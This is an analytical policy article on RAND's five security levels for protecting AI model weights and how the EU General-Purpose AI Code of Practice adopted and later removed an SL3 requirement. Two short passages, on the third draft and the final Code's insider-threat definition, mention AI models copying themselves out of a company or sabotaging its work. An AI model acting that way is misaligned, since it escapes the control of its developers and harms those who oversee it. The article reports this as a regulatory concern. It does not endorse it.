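# RAND's AI Security Levels in Government Guidance and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

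## RAND's five security levels and how official texts can use them

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, for rating how well a company protects the weights of an advanced AI model. Model weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that RAND, an American non-profit research institute, announced on 30 May 2024 in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). RAND sorted attackers into five classes by capability, from amateurs to the most capable states, and matched each class to the security level with the same number.

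Regulators have to decide how much protection is enough, and RAND's scale gave them terms they could use to specify it. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For a time, its drafts made SL3 a minimum. How firmly such a reference binds a company depends on which part of RAND's scheme the drafters use.

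### What a thief gains from the weights

A leading model's weights fit in one large file but are expensive to produce. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, at a cost that RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer can't monitor the users of a stolen copy or restrict what they ask of it.

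RAND also had a practical reason for concentrating on weights, which are easier to protect than a model's architecture. Many employees need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes and few people need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's scheme to research know-how, also distinguishes weights from know-how, because a stolen weight file provides a usable capability at once, while a stolen training technique helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

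Industry executives disagreed about how much attention protecting model weights deserves. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of the AI developer Anthropic, said he spent almost half his time thinking about it. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, replied in the same article that it was too late, because capable models were already free to download and people knew how to train more. Falcon's objection applies to models no better than the free ones, but much less to models well ahead of them. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told VentureBeat that the worry was about future models. RAND's scheme excludes models whose weights are already public, but it does not settle which of the others are worth guarding.

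### How RAND built the scale

The 2023 interim version listed about 40 ways to steal weights, according to VentureBeat. The final report lists 38 such attack vectors in nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, compromising suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND found real-world precedents for the vast majority of them.

RAND drew much of its material from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and six were government national security staff; the rest were industry security specialists, independent AI experts and insider threat specialists. RAND thanks Clinton, among others, by name. It also designed the levels to fit the safety frameworks that some developers had already published, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safety and security measures, and it cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy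 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) described the levels before RAND published its report and suggested that AI companies use them to develop such frameworks. RAND and the companies therefore shared ideas before any regulator used the levels, so a similarity between a company's framework and an official text is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

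RAND next scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding at that step against an average technology company with ordinary defences, and a score of 5 means the chance is more than 80 percent. RAND initially placed the countermeasure to an attack at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for the third, so this rule places defences against it at SL3. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for the first three classes and 3 for the fourth, so defences against it start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in rounds of consultation.

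The cut-off is loose because, as RAND warns, repeated attempts raise the overall odds of success. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance, ten independent attempts would have an almost 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND's counts are also approximate. The number of attack vectors likely out of reach for the three weaker classes but not for states is eight in the main text, about a dozen in a summary figure, and nine when counted from the scores.

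### The five attacker classes and the levels that answer them

RAND calls the attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The staff, time and money are rough ceilings for a single operation.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Head start | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
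| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive resources | SL3: likely thwarts these attackers |
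| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

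The budget grows unevenly between classes, tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. OC3 is the most mixed class because it includes both disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 list therefore covers both. The class names are only illustrative, and the definition takes precedence where the two differ.

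SL1 and SL2 consist of good ordinary practices, such as prompt software updates, multifactor authentication, encrypted storage, and an outside security review. SL2 does not address insider threats, although RAND ranks insiders among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, a company must protect the weights from its own staff. It keeps them in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and even authorised researchers reach them only through interfaces that make copying hard. One interface that RAND proposes lets researchers run any code they like on the server but limits the output, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. A year of output at that rate is about 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. SL3 also requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, an elite outside team to try to break in, and two independent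 layers of security between an attacker and the weights. Many existing research workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals, don't meet SL3 because they give full access to the weights.

The opponents at SL4 include intelligence agencies, which may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND therefore no longer relies on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Hardware must enforce the limits on output, and the number of independent security layers rises to four. The company should also use confidential computing, which protects the weights while a processor is working with them. In mid-2024, RAND described this technique as not yet ready for production use. The SL4 list also includes measures outside computing, such as occasional integrity tests for employees and the vetting of investors.

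RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. At this level, the weights would sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies in production. Nobody would have unsupervised access to the weights. They would have eight independent layers of security, and their protection would match what the United States requires for its most sensitive classified information. If a production system failed, staff would have to accept the outage rather than plug an outside device into the isolated network. Models that serve customers over the internet are the hardest to protect because they need some connection, and RAND called for new hardware to guard them. RAND thought that developing and deploying the necessary measures might take around five years, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*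 (2026), which cites RAND's report, is an effort to write a standard for this level.

### Goal and benchmark

Every level has two parts, and an official text can adopt one without the other. The RAND security goal is that a given class of attacker would probably fail to steal the weights. The RAND benchmark is the list of concrete measures that RAND estimates a company needs at a minimum to meet that goal.

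The SL3 benchmark and the SL3 goal can diverge widely, for example over access to the weights. The benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an output-limited interface, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. A company with 25 authorised copiers misses the benchmark but might still meet the goal if its other controls are strong enough. If a company has only 20 but has forgotten a poorly guarded copy on another server, it meets this item and still fails the goal. RAND's experts disagreed about the numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

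*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in which one developer ties its levels to RAND's "security goals and principles" and expressly not to the benchmarks. It also criticises the developer's promise of security "generally aligned with" a RAND level as vague. The criticism is fair, because a company that adopts only the goal can choose its own measures, and outsiders then need another way to tell whether it has met the goal.

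RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It wanted them to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them, and expected to correct them over time. This caution is slightly at odds with the design. General cybersecurity frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, but RAND deliberately kept its benchmarks more prescriptive, reasoning that organisations left to themselves can reach very different ideas of what is secure. RAND thought this tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm the public.

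The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An SL3 requirement therefore has more expert agreement behind it than a requirement for SL4 or SL5.

RAND did not specify which models need which security level. It left that decision to companies and governments, who would have to weigh a model's capabilities, the threat to national security and whether others already offer something comparable. Any official text that assigns SL3 to a class of models therefore includes a judgement that RAND did not make.

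### Four ways to use the levels

An official text can require a specific RAND level, cite RAND as an example, describe attackers in terms that match a RAND level, or not reflect the levels at all.

A required level is a numbered RAND level that serves as a minimum. Drafters can require either the level's benchmark or its goal, and that choice determines what a regulator can check. If they require the SL3 benchmark, an inspector can check each item on a list, such as the number of people with permission to copy weights. Requiring the SL3 goal means the inspector has to judge whether the company's evidence, such as the results of outside break-in tests, shows that ten professionals with $1 million and several months would probably fail to steal the weights, as would a senior researcher with inside access. That judgment takes more skill and leaves more room for dispute, though if a company's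 plans cover only lone hackers, the plans themselves show that it falls short.

Compliance with a list of measures is easier to check, but the list goes out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which discusses security controls that regulation may require of AI developers, stresses that the effectiveness of AI-specific defences remains uncertain. RAND likewise expected its recommendations on such defences to change rapidly. A rule that copied the 2024 benchmark word for word could keep requiring companies to use its measures after better ones were available.

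An official text uses RAND's report as a named example when it cites the report as useful guidance but sets no security level. A regulator can then ask whether a company consulted the report and why it chose its level of protection. If the company answers that it considers SL2 sufficient, the regulator cannot find a breach based on the citation alone, because any required minimum has to come from elsewhere in the text.

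A matching attacker description covers the same attackers as a RAND level without naming RAND, for instance by calling for protection against insiders and organised criminals. This can bind a company quite tightly, because the regulator can check that the security plan addresses those attackers and can demand evidence that the defences would hold. But without RAND's figures for staff, time and money, "organised criminals" might mean a gang sending bulk phishing emails or a syndicate that spends months on one target, and the company will be tempted to prepare for the gang. Such wording is also weak evidence of RAND's influence, because developers often sorted security tiers by type of attacker in their own policies before RAND's 2024 report.

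If an official text mentions neither RAND nor its attacker classes, the regulator can enforce only the security duties that the text sets out. A company may still use RAND's levels internally, but the regulator cannot use that text to require it to meet them.

The main official texts come from the EU, the British and American governments, and the international expert panel behind the International AI Safety Report.

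| Date | Origin | Text |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | EU | First draft of the EU Code |
| December 2024 | EU | Second draft of the EU Code |
| January 2025 | International expert panel | International AI Safety Report |
| January 2025 | Britain | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI |
| March 2025 | EU | Third draft of the EU Code |
| July 2025 | EU | Final EU Code |
| July 2025 | United States | America's AI Action Plan |

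## How the SL3 requirement entered and left the drafts of the EU Code

The November 2024 draft of the EU Code named no RAND level. The December draft made SL3 a minimum, the March 2025 draft kept it, and the final text in July left it out. Independent experts wrote the drafts. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, had selected them to chair four working groups. The group on technical risk mitigation, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handled security. Its rules apply only to models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

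### A first draft without a level

Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and the other chairs issued the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November. Under its Measure 12, a Signatory (a company that signs the Code) would state in its safety framework which security measures it would take at each tier of risk. Sub-Measure 12.2 covered the unreleased weights and any other unreleased assets or information needed to train or use the model. The drafters suggested four kinds of protection: guarding the weights in storage, in transit and in use; controlling access and hardening interfaces; commissioning break-in tests and accredited reviews; and screening for insider threats. RAND had recommended all four in May, but they are common security measures, so the overlap is weak evidence that the drafters drew on RAND.

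The draft described no outside attacker. The AI Office could have asked whether a company's plan was proportionate to the risk, but it would have had no fixed standard to judge the plan by. The chairs knew this part was unfinished. They asked, beside the sub-measure, which cybersecurity standards should apply at each tier of risk and how those standards should differ from those in other fields. Participants had until 28 November to comment, and the survey on the draft drew 354 responses.

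### The SL3 benchmark in the second draft

The chairs published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024. Commitment 12 required Signatories to defend the weights and associated assets against highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged, but did not require, companies that expected states to attempt a theft to meet SL4 or above.

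The chairs explained briefly that feedback had asked for more concrete mitigations, so they had specified a level they believed to be appropriate and expected further feedback on it. They did not report that any respondent had proposed SL3, so on this account they chose the level themselves.

Seven measures followed, five of them lists of security practices. A Signatory would keep a register of every device and location that held the weights, store the weights on machines dedicated to equally sensitive material, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, and run background checks on anyone who might reasonably gain access. Each list was a minimum, introduced with the words "will include, but is not limited to". Two proposed performance indicators, the share of interfaces with the specified controls and the share of copies under protection, had targets of 100 percent.

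The lists differed from RAND's SL3 benchmark. The drafters told companies to limit the number of people with direct access to the weights, but left out RAND's numerical ceilings. They also included confidential computing "once available and practical", although RAND had placed that technique at SL4. A Signatory therefore had to follow both the Code's list and RAND's, but the phrase "in line with" did not specify how closely it had to match RAND's. A company that exceeded one of RAND's ceilings was in breach only on a strict reading of that phrase.

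The chairs were also inconsistent about listing specific measures. In the commitment on safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, they argued that an outcome-based approach was probably the most effective because a fixed set of measures could become outdated or even counterproductive. They did not apply this reasoning to security until the next draft.

### What companies objected to

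The survey on the second draft received 336 responses. Two company papers in the German parliament's lobby register set out objections to the draft's security text in some detail.

The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by unnamed model providers, called Commitment 12 overly prescriptive and asked for Measures 12.3, on stored weights, and 12.4, on interfaces and access, to be deleted. It argued that intellectual property rules already cover model weights. This argument is weak because those rules help a company pursue a thief it can identify, whereas the drafters were concerned with what a thief might do with the model. Lawsuits are also little threat to a criminal syndicate abroad.

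The companies' objections to the details were stronger. They found the terms "algorithmic insights" and "non-controlled devices" unclear, and said the clause on confidential computing did not make clear when the duty would begin. They objected to the rule on dedicated devices because it prescribed a means, when they thought the Code should set "outcome-based security goals". They also complained that the controls were untested, though that is not true of encryption or access monitoring. Finally, they said the commitment was a poor fit for open-source developers. This last point has some merit, since a company planning to publish its weights would have had to protect them at SL3 until the day of release.

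Microsoft made a similar case in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. The paper carries no company name, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) records that it went to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, under a registration number that Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) assigns to Microsoft Deutschland. Microsoft wanted security measures that were "more risk-based and outcome-oriented" and that distinguished between more and less sensitive assets. It also asked the drafters to defer to technical standards where feasible and gave eight examples, four of which were already in the second draft. RAND's report was not among the eight. The chairs' deadline for written comments was 15 January, and this copy went to a ministry, so the paper is better evidence of Microsoft's position than of what the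 chairs read.

Neither paper mentions RAND or SL3. In both, the companies object to lists of measures, but they do not argue that protection against criminal syndicates and insiders is too much to require.

CCIA Europe (2024), a trade association of technology companies, complained more broadly that the second draft would introduce measures that directly threaten the safety and security of AI models. It may have had in mind the deep access to models that another part of the draft promised outside evaluators. In the joint position paper, the providers called that access a red line, partly because it could create security vulnerabilities and conflict with Commitment 12.

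### From benchmark to goal in the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 11 March. Its security commitment, renumbered II.7, still covered non-state adversaries and insiders, but the standard was now "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The drafters repeated the SL3 goal in each of the five measures that listed practices, and changed the practices from minimums to illustrative examples. They explained in a note that they had adopted an outcome-based approach, which let companies choose their own tools and techniques, because respondents had criticised the security measures as too prescriptive.

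Under the December text, for example, a company that stored weights on a machine also used for less sensitive work broke the rule on dedicated devices, however good its other defences were. The March text would have allowed that arrangement if the company could show that OC3 attackers would still probably fail to steal the weights. But a company that had met every requirement on the December list would have fallen short of the March standard if a capable team of outside testers had managed to copy the model.

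The companies had some freedom over methods, but their measures had to be in line with current technical standards, such as NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The drafters did not define "or equivalent". Presumably a company could have used another scale, or its own description of the attackers, if it promised protection at least as strong.

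Several smaller edits match complaints in the joint position paper. "Non-controlled devices" became "unmanaged devices". The register of devices and locations became a "secure internal registry", after the providers warned that disclosing where they store weights could be a security risk. Confidential computing now applied only "if feasible". The chairs also defined associated assets, but companies are unlikely to have welcomed the definition, which covered any information critical to training, including training data and code.

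In other respects the third draft was stricter than the second. It counted AI systems among the insider threats, so Signatories would also have to guard against a model copying itself outside the company or sabotaging the company's work. More importantly, the second draft had only encouraged Signatories to reach SL4, but Measure II.7.8 of the third required them to pursue at least the SL4 goal, or its equivalent, if they reasonably foresaw threats from OC4 attackers, such as intelligence agencies.

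A leading developer would have struggled to deny foreseeing such threats. According to RAND's figures, an OC4 operation costs far less than training a leading model, so a state agency would have had an obvious reason to try. On this reading, the March text made SL3 the minimum for every Signatory with a systemic-risk model and pointed the strongest developers towards SL4, on which RAND's experts agreed less. A company could have contested that reading, because the drafters did not say who decides what is reasonably foreseeable.

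The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) set 30 March as the deadline for comments and reported the chairs' view that clear commitments had to leave room to adapt as technology evolved. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve industry associations called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step and complained that its reporting obligations, which are separate from the question of how well a company must protect its model weights, were still too cumbersome.

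### The final text drops the level

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the three groups responsible for safety and security, published the final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, on 10 July, more than two months after the 2 May deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces it with a statement by the chairs in a web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The final version includes neither SL3 nor SL4. Instead, each company defines its own Security Goal, and RAND's report remains only as an example of guidance.

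Removing the level was one of several changes to the security text.

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | SL3 benchmark | SL3 goal or equivalent | None |
| State attackers | Encouragement to reach SL4 or above | Duty to pursue the SL4 goal or equivalent if OC4 threats are reasonably foreseeable | Part of the Security Goal if the company expects them |
| Assets besides the weights | Associated assets such as unreleased algorithmic insights | The same, plus training data and code | No specific duty to keep them secret |
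| Listed measures | Minimum | Illustrative examples | Default, open to substitution |
| Models weaker than a freely downloadable one | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
| Timing | Every copy and version, from before training | Same period, with priority for riskier models | Staged as the model's capabilities grow |

The drafts expanded the protection of research know-how between December and March, but the final text dropped it. The final list of measures refers throughout to model "parameters", and the only measure on training data is to check it for tampering, which protects the model from sabotage but does not keep the data secret. The joint position paper had called the term "algorithmic insights" unclear. Removing the protection of know-how also brought the Code closer to RAND's 2024 report, which concentrates on weights.

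The new exemption covers any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. This addresses William Falcon's objection about free models, but only for these weaker models. In both earlier drafts, the duty ended only when a company deleted the weights or released them openly.

More surprisingly, the listed measures, which were only examples in the March draft, became obligations again in July. An appendix pairs each measure with the objective it serves, and a company may depart from a measure only if it adopts an alternative that achieves the same objective. The drafters removed the item on dedicated devices, which the joint paper had criticized. But they restored the limit on the number of people with direct access to the weights, which they had dropped in March, and added periodic integrity testing of staff, which RAND recommends only from SL4 upwards. A company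 that signed in July therefore had more specific instructions than the March draft would have given it, but no overall level of protection that it was required to reach.

### Why the level disappeared

The chairs did not explain the removal, so any account of their reasons is inference. In December and March they had attached notes to the security text describing their changes, but the final Commitment 6 has no such note. In their statement accompanying the final text, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect either to RAND or security.

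The complaint about prescriptiveness is the only documented reason for a change to the SL3 clause. It explains the move from benchmark to goal in March, but it does not explain the July changes very well. In July the chairs turned the examples back into obligations and deleted the one element that left the choice of methods to the company. They would have had little reason to do this if they had still been trying to make the text less prescriptive.

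Campaign groups instead blamed lobbying for the Code's weaknesses in general. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* describes a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that large technology companies, particularly American ones, had pressed the Commission to weaken the Code and had enjoyed structural advantages from early in the process. The loss of SL3 fits that account, but the rest of the security text fits it less well, because the providers behind the joint paper had asked for the measures on stored weights and on interfaces to be removed entirely, and the final Code contains detailed versions of both. Companies may have raised SL3 in workshops or private meetings, in which case their written objections are a poor guide to what influenced the drafters.

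Another possibility, suggested by the chairs' remark about legal constraints, is that the drafters dropped SL3 because it was hard to justify under the AI Act. The Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection for a model and its physical infrastructure, and the final Commitment 6 uses the same wording. Companies had complained repeatedly that the drafts went beyond the Act. A numbered minimum from an American research institute would have been easy to criticise on those grounds, particularly as the Act directs drafters towards international approaches. The chairs had given as examples standards from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations, and RAND is neither. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies including Microsoft, praised the final version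 for its flexibility and its closer fit with the scope of the Act. The legal explanation seems the most plausible of those available because it accounts for why the final text dropped an outside standard but kept detailed measures of its own, though no statement by the chairs confirms it.

The number of companies affected may also have mattered. In December, the chairs warned that they might need a more detailed system of tiers if many more providers came into scope. In July, they said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that the threshold of 10^25 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years. A uniform SL3 requirement is easier to defend for a few leading developers than for the developers of all those models.

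CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), issued the day the Code was published, still described the Code as a disproportionate burden on AI providers, even though the SL3 requirement had been removed.

### The merits of a fixed level

The first argument for a fixed level concerns competition between developers. Security at SL3 costs money and slows research. A developer that chooses which attackers to defend against can spend less and move faster by choosing weak ones, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. RAND had kept its benchmarks prescriptive for much the same reason. A common minimum removes the advantage of choosing weak attackers, and the chairs had listed a level playing field among the purposes of the Code.

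An SL3 requirement also gives companies time to prepare. The chairs noted in the third draft that some mitigations, especially security ones, can take up to a year to put in place. A company that knows it must reach SL3 can start before it trains the model. If it sets its own goal and only learns from a later exchange with the AI Office that the goal was too low, the model's weights may have been exposed for months.

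Existing practice gives this case limited support. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for precedents for the third draft's safety and security measures, and found relevant passages. The paper took no position on what the Code should require, and a company can publish a passage about security without having reached SL3.

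The most serious objection to a fixed level is that it treats different models the same way. RAND had left open which models need which level, but the December and March drafts applied SL3 to every model with systemic risk, a category based largely on the amount of computation used in training. A model can fall into this category and still give a thief little beyond what freely downloadable models already provide.

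A second difficulty is that RAND's report is a single document from 2024, while the chairs wanted the Code to refer to sources that change with the field, such as consensus standards and guidance from the AI Office. This is a much stronger objection to the benchmark than to the goal, because a description of attackers stays usable for longer than a list of measures, even if better hacking tools let the same group do more with its money.

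The drafters could have kept the SL3 goal alongside the exemption for weaker models and the staged timetable that they adopted in July. That would have met most of the companies' written objections, but not the complaint that the Code went further than the Act. The AI Office would still have needed specialists to judge whether a company's defences would stop an OC3 attacker. In their July statement, the chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that the Commission's hiring rules were making recruitment hard.

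## What the final EU Code requires on security, and where RAND remains

The final EU Code requires Signatories to plan for attackers who closely match RAND's OC3 class, but it sets no numbered security level. A glossary entry describes these attackers as having almost the same staff, time and budget as in RAND's definition. Although the entry doesn't mention RAND, it binds companies much more firmly than the Code's one citation of RAND's report.

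### What signing proves

The underlying duty comes from Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk. The Act does not define "adequate", and following the Code is one way for companies to show that they comply.

A Signatory has an accepted method of showing that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can still find its protection inadequate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance and warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, companies may rely on a code of practice until there is a European harmonised standard, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Following the standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that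 regulators assume it complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University in the United States, overstated the Code's legal effect when it wrote, in the month of publication, that the Code offered this presumption.

A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duty and must show compliance in another way. CSET expected the Code to matter for these companies too, as a sign of the depth and rigour regulators might look for.

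### The attackers a company must plan for

Under Measure 6.1, each company writes its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security must stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". In setting the goal, the company must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

Two glossary entries remove most of the freedom this wording would otherwise give a company to choose weak opponents. One defines "including" as introducing a minimum set, so a company must cover both outsiders and insiders. The other defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one target, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Apart from the currency, these are RAND's figures for the external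 half of OC3. The match on staff, time, budget and infrastructure is too close to be a coincidence, and the March draft had explicitly named the SL3 goal.

The Code defines insider threats more broadly than RAND does. Its definition covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and adds accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems.

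The final Code thus contains a matching attacker description, which is unusually firm because it includes numbers. A company can't satisfy Measure 6.1 by preparing only for a gang that sends bulk phishing emails. The drafters removed the SL3 label in July 2025 but kept the attacker description, so the change was smaller than it looks from the commitment alone.

The final Code no longer includes RAND's statement of how well the defences must work. Defences that meet RAND's SL3 goal would probably stop the attackers that level covers, but under Measure 6.1 a company only has to specify which attackers its defences are meant to stop. Commitment 6 requires the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release to be "acceptable", by criteria the company sets itself. Two companies could therefore name the same attackers and accept different odds of losing their model weights.

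Other parts of the Code limit this discretion. The company must justify its criteria and include a safety margin that allows for attackers getting around its defences. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may not go on developing, selling or using the model until it fixes the problem. In principle, poor security can therefore delay a release.

The Code gives state attackers much less attention. A Security Goal can include them only as "other expected threat actors", and the glossary doesn't describe them. A company that includes them must decide for itself whether its goal covers an intelligence agency's routine operation (OC4) or a top-priority campaign (OC5).

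### From the goal to the measures

Measure 6.2 requires mitigations that meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix contains 25 objectives in five groups: general security, protection of unreleased weights, hardening of interfaces to those weights, insider threats, and assurance that the defences work. Each objective has a default measure. For example, a company keeps a secure registry of devices and locations to account for every stored copy of the weights, unless it can achieve that objective another way.

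The word "including" makes the appendix's 25 measures a minimum here too, so a company that has adopted all of them still falls short if ten professionals with €1 million could get past them.

Several measures apply only "as appropriate", including red-teaming (hiring or assigning people to attack the company's own systems) and confidential computing. This wording leaves companies limited room to skip them, because Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The preamble adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond accepted best practice. A company could reasonably skip confidential computing if it showed that other controls already kept the risk acceptable. Expense alone would be a weak reason for a large developer, although the preamble also calls for proportionality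 and for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

Companies may phase in security as a model becomes more capable. To keep them from improvising, the Code requires each company to describe in its safety framework, in advance and at a high level, the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier of risk. The AI Office can later compare this plan with what the company did.

### What the AI Office receives

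The company must give the AI Office its safety framework, without redactions, within five business days of approving it internally. The detailed evidence belongs in the Model Report. Measure 7.3, point 3, requires the company to describe:

- its Security Goal
- all the security mitigations it has implemented
- how those mitigations meet the goal, and how far they align with relevant international standards or other relevant guidance
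- its justification for any substitute for a measure in Appendix 4.

RAND's report is the only example of guidance in the third item. The company must compare itself with a document, but it may choose which one. It could use an international information security standard and never mention RAND.

The citation is still somewhat useful in practice, because RAND's lists give officials a ready set of questions and a company that doesn't use the one document named in the Code may have to explain why. A company that chooses RAND should state whether it is claiming to meet the goal or the benchmark, since the clause covers both.

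The AI Office might not receive the full account of how a company protects a model until three weeks after customers have started using it. A Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it first submits an interim report. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe material changes to the risk landscape, but it need not contain the security items in Measure 7.3.

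For its most capable models on the market, the company then updates the report at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed. If a model's weights leave secure storage in a serious breach, the company must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

#### External reviews

Outside reviewers could provide the best evidence that a company meets its Security Goal, but the rules on using them are among the weakest in Commitment 6 and its appendix. Appendix 4.5 lists regular independent security reviews as the default form of external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company with a strong security team can argue that this condition doesn't apply.

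Measure 7.4 then requires the company to include "any available" reports from such reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. If no review took place, the company has nothing to include, and Measure 7.4 does not require it to explain why. By contrast, a company that used no independent evaluator to test a model for dangerous capabilities must justify the omission. The AI Office could still ask for assurance under the rest of Appendix 4.5, which includes frequent red-teaming, but the company's own staff may do the red-teaming.

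RAND was stricter, even at a lower security level. Its SL2 benchmark calls for an accredited outside organisation to review the system and try to break into it before anyone considers it secure.

The public sees even less, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. CSET criticised these limits for reducing outside scrutiny. The criticism has some force for security, because a company could describe its defences in general terms without saying which attackers they should stop. Publishing a list of attacker classes would help a thief very little, although much of the detail about the defences has to stay secret.

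### Appendix 4 beside the SL3 benchmark

The Code and RAND's SL3 benchmark cover many of the same subjects. SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2, so some of the overlap comes from those lower levels.

| Subject | EU Code, Appendix 4 | RAND's SL3 benchmark | The Code compared with SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and keys | At least 256-bit encryption in storage and transport; keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip | 256-bit encryption in storage and a key management system, both from SL2 | Matches; more specific about where keys go |
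| Copies of the weights | Registry of all devices and locations; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | A few central locations; several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | Softer |
| Machines that hold weights | No rule against sharing with less secure uses | Dedicated devices | Missing |
| Confidential computing | As appropriate | Not until SL4 | Goes further |
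| Number of people with access | A limit on unhardened access, with no figure; authorisations checked at least every six months | Ceilings of 100, 50 and 20 people, depending on the type of access | Softer |
| Interfaces to the weights | Hardening, for example by limiting output | Only interfaces that make copying hard | Softer |
| Insider checks | Background checks on people who have or might get access; integrity tests | Background checks on all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with access | Narrower checks, but adds integrity tests, which RAND leaves to SL4 |
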